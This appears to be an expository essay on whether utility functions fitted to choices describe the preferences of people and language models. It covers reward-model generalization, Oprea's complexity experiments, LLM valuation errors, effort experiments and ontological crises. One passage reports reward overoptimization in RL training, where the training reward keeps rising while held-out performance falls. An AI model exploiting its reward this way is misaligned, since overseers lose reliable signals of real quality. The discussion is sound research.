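In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models change their rankings when the user asks for something different. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying in traits such as formality, length and technicality. They then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give at a safety workshop for teenagers.

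None of the 24 reward models ranked the suitable response above an unsuitable one in more than 70% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The best model picked the suitable response from all four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Still, a reward model used to select the best of several drafts will probably miss many specific requests about style.

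Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for difficult cases automatically. They had ten reward models score responses to 1,000 rewritten prompts. For each pair of models, they picked the ten comparisons on which the two disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better. The reward models' agreement with this judge ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%.

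When two reward models favour opposite responses, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average has to be near 50%, and it is 49.9%. This low figure isn't an error rate for ordinary responses. The ranking of the models is more informative. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, although it does much better on the standard benchmark RewardBench 2 and got 68% of pairs right in Zhou and Li's test, close to the best result. A model's good score on one set of unfamiliar responses is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

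Small changes can make a familiar response unfamiliar to a reward model. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, altered the inputs to reward models in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing. Accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to significantly below chance. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to other kinds of alteration. This supports the explanation that the weights were undetermined, because the extra training supplies pairs that the original data lacked, in which the wording changes but the quality doesn't.

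Training a chatbot on a reward deliberately changes its answers to raise its score, which produces unfamiliar responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a language model during training on medical rubrics. Its training reward and its score on a separate, harder medical test both rose for about 240 steps. The test score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. In science, the test score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

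This decline isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 of the model's answers against an answer key. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so the model never found a way to earn undeserved reward. But the training lasted only 100 steps and used questions with definite answers. Keeping a reward accurate is harder without an answer key, as with advice or style.

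### When options are hard to evaluate

An option can also be unfamiliar because it is complicated. An agent that chooses well between simple options may misjudge a complicated one, and a utility function fitted to its choices will represent the misjudgment as a preference.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this on people. He showed participants a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant received the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

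Participants overvalued lotteries with a small chance of $25 and undervalued those with a large chance, which is a familiar pattern. They made almost the same errors with the mirrors, where the pattern was 97% as strong. People who showed it more with lotteries also tended to show it more with mirrors (correlation 0.62). Simplifying the arithmetic by using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference.

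Economists usually explain the pattern with a curved probability weight, like the function w in rank-dependent utility. But the same curve would also fit the mirrors, which involve no probabilities. If the curve instead reflects how people handle complicated descriptions, it should disappear when someone restates the option as "$22.50 for certain". A utility function that includes the curve would then mispredict choices between simple options.

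Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disputed the result in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025). They found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on questions that checked their understanding of the instructions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and showed the usual pattern only with lotteries. Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce the pattern. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will pick $12.50 on average, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50.

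Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train participants, who learned from their errors. He also showed that the pattern remains among participants who made no errors on these questions when it is measured by the mean instead of the median, and that about three-quarters of their mistakes went in the expected direction. This weakens the claim that the effect vanishes, but it doesn't rule out Simonsohn's explanation, because random answers would shift the mean in the same direction. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that participants who consistently valued more boxes of $25 above fewer also valued mirrors much more accurately.

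The most direct evidence comes from *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments covered more than 4,000 people. In some versions, the researchers stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and they also checked whether each participant understood this. Among participants who understood, caution about small gambles remained strong, as did the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found when they divided all the chances of winning by four, but the matching errors in riskless tasks shrank sharply for both. So it seems unlikely that most of people's departures from expected utility are mistakes about complicated descriptions. However, many participants who passed the checks still made plain errors in the riskless tasks, so complexity does distort choices to some extent.

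Mirrors would be a useful control for language models too. If a model undervalues both a 90% chance of $25 and a guaranteed payment of 90% of $25, its choices don't justify fitting a curved probability weighting function.

### Adding up many small steps

A linear function values a distant option by multiplying the value of a small change by the number of changes. In their main tests, Ford and colleagues at Cornell University found that language models' price judgments contradict each other. They also tested this kind of extrapolation by asking six models how much a large change, such as a much bigger apartment, was worth to a user. They then split the same change into 2, 4, 8 or 16 smaller ones, asked about each, and added up the answers.

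The table shows how far the sum was from the direct answer, as a percentage of the average price of the two offers.

| Model | 2 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.7% | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.3% | 25.2% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 12.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.6% | 17.1% | 16.2% |

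For all six models, the error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. Small biases could cause this. Suppose a model values 400 extra square feet at $400 a month, but each of 16 steps of 25 square feet at $30, perhaps because it tends to give round numbers. The steps then add up to $480. A $5 bias would hardly matter in one answer, but the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

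The test included only two changes in apartment size and two in flight time, so the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.8 with 16 steps, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 32.8%. Ford and colleagues don't claim that the error follows a general law, and for two models the error fell slightly between 8 and 16 steps. But the results are a good reason to ask a model about a few large changes directly before relying on a sum of small ones.

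### From choosing an outcome to working for it

A fitted utility might predict every choice between two outcomes and still fail to predict any other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they choose. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among numbers of people or animals saved and among political policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Many of those choices were probably easy, since the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which don't come in amounts.

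Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's utility scale, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promise.

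The judges saw no difference in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. In the rest, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
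| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities don't measure desires that motivate the models. The models had room to improve, since a plain request for effort improved the same kinds of writing. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger effects, which suggests that the gaps weren't simply too small. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better writing than a competition with no outcome attached. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

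The experiment may still have been a poor test of the preferences. Picking "A" over "B" takes a model no effort, so a slight preference is enough to decide the answer. Improving an essay helps only if the sponsor exists and the improvement wins the competition, and a model may treat both as uncertain. The effect of asking for effort doesn't depend on that uncertainty, because training rewards models for following instructions whatever the stakes. The models did write worse when success would fund something harmful, so the sponsor did affect their writing. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that safety training probably covers, so the weaker writing may have been a partial refusal rather than a response to low utility.

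Preferences could also affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance. So the results are strong evidence that utilities fitted to forced choices don't predict effort, at least in these seven models, but only moderate evidence that the models lack preferences.

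### Outcomes that nobody had listed

All these tests used outcomes that the researchers could describe in advance. An agent may also face an outcome it had never conceived of, which its utility function doesn't cover. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) developed a theory of how a rational agent should respond when it becomes aware of something new. Suppose an agent thinks a medicine has a 60% chance of curing a patient and a 40% chance of doing nothing. It then learns of a side effect and gives it a probability of 10%. On their theory, the old probabilities shrink to 54% and 36%, so a cure is still one and a half times as likely as no effect. The utilities of the old outcomes stay the same. But nothing in the agent's earlier choices determines the utility of the side effect, so researchers have to ask the agent about it.

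In later work, Karni and Vierø considered an agent that suspects its list of possible outcomes is incomplete and can assign a utility to "something I haven't thought of". Suppose an action has a 95% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 5% chance of a surprise, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent gives surprises a utility of −20, the action is worth 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the agent does nothing. This utility measures the agent's caution about the unknown, but it is a single number that covers both minor inconveniences and disasters.

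The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which is that some experiences change the person who has to evaluate them. Someone who has never tasted durian can't know what it is like. The same is true of parenthood, which can also change what a person cares about. Suppose the utilities fitted to someone's current choices are 4 for parenthood and 6 for a life without children, but would be 9 and 3 after they had a child. A perfect fit to their current choices predicts what they would choose today, but it doesn't settle whether the current or the later utilities should guide the decision.

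One reply to Paul is that people can learn from others who have had the experience and treat their own reaction as an uncertain outcome. This seems reasonable for durian, but it doesn't resolve parenthood, where the later utilities may conflict with the present ones even if they are perfectly predictable. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests combining the utilities of a person's present and future selves in a weighted sum. In the example, parenthood has the higher sum if the future self's weight is above 0.25. But the choices don't determine that weight, and the two selves' scales may not have a common unit, just as Ann's and Bob's didn't. The same question arises for an AI system that further training would change, because utilities fitted before the training describe only the earlier version.

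### When the picture of the world changes

A utility function can lose its meaning even if no new outcome appears and the agent's values stay the same. In 2011, Peter de Blanc pointed out that an agent's utility function refers to things in its current model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things. He called this an ontological crisis.

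Suppose an AI system assigns a utility of 1 to each user it helps, and its model of the world treats every account as a user. It then learns that some families share an account and some people have several. Its old utility function doesn't determine whether to count accounts or people. If every account in its earlier experience belonged to exactly one person, both rules fit all its past choices, just as two sets of weights fitted every answer whose length was twice its detail.

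De Blanc proposed a method for simple models with a finite number of states. It looks for the correspondence between old and new states that best preserves how each state leads to others, then transfers the old utilities to the new states. This works well if the new model mostly adds detail to the old one. But the method may match states that behave alike and differ in what the designers care about. For example, accounts and people may behave in nearly the same way in the system's data, even if its designers care only about people.

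Another approach is to do without a fixed list of outcomes. In the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, from the 1960s, an agent assigns values to propositions, such as "the user is satisfied". If a proposition can come true in two ways that exclude each other, A and B, its value is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = ( P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B) ) / ( P(A) + P(B) )

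Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.3 to the user being satisfied quickly, an outcome worth 10, and probability 0.1 to the user being satisfied slowly, an outcome worth 6. Satisfaction is then worth (3 + 0.6)/0.4 = 9. The agent can later split "quickly" into finer cases, such as with and without a human's help, but it never has to reach a complete description of the world. The values of the finer cases, weighted by probability, must still average 10, so they could be 12 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.1.

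The AI researcher Abram Demski argued in 2020 that assigning utilities directly to propositions is a better foundation for AI agents than a utility function on complete worlds. An agent might care whether someone ever presses a certain button. If nobody has pressed it so far, the agent can't calculate the utility of an endless history from the finite part it has seen, but it can still assign an expected utility to the proposition "someone eventually presses the button".

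Jeffrey and Bolker's theory keeps one kind of linearity, since the value of a proposition is still a probability-weighted average. It also still assumes completeness, and it applies only to propositions the agent can already express, so it doesn't help with an entirely new concept. If a proposition has a value of 10, the theory requires only that the values of its finer cases average to 10 when weighted by probability, so it doesn't determine the individual values. The theory is also harder to fit, because a proposition's value can change when only the agent's beliefs do. For example, the value of "the user is satisfied" falls from 9 to 8 if slow and quick satisfaction become equally likely. In general, the agent's preferences don't determine a unique probability for each proposition, so different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choices.

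### Redescribing options until the theory fits

As with the Allais choices and the coffee robot, a defender of utility functions can answer many of these cases by describing the options in more detail. Maurice seemed to have no utility function because he preferred Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. But staying home is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains, and not when it is Rome. If these count as two different options, all his choices fit a utility function that assigns 3 to staying home instead of going to Rome, 2 to Rome, 1 to the mountains, and 0 to staying home instead of going to the mountains.

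The reply is convincing here because it uses Maurice's own reason, but without some restriction it could defend anyone's preferences. If every outcome in *Utility Engineering* counted as a different option in each pair, each option would appear in only one comparison. Giving every chosen option a utility of 1 and every rejected option 0 would then fit any set of answers perfectly, even answers chosen by coin flip. Those utilities would predict nothing about a new pair, because both options in it would be new.

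John Broome, who devised the Maurice example, proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This blocks arbitrary distinctions, but it requires a judgment about which preferences are rational, and that judgment can't be read off the choices. For prediction, a more practical rule is to keep an added distinction only if it improves predictions for pairs left out of the fit. If cowardice explains Maurice's choices, he should also choose a frightening sea voyage over staying home, even though he would choose Rome over the voyage. If he stays home instead, the redescription has predicted his choice wrongly.
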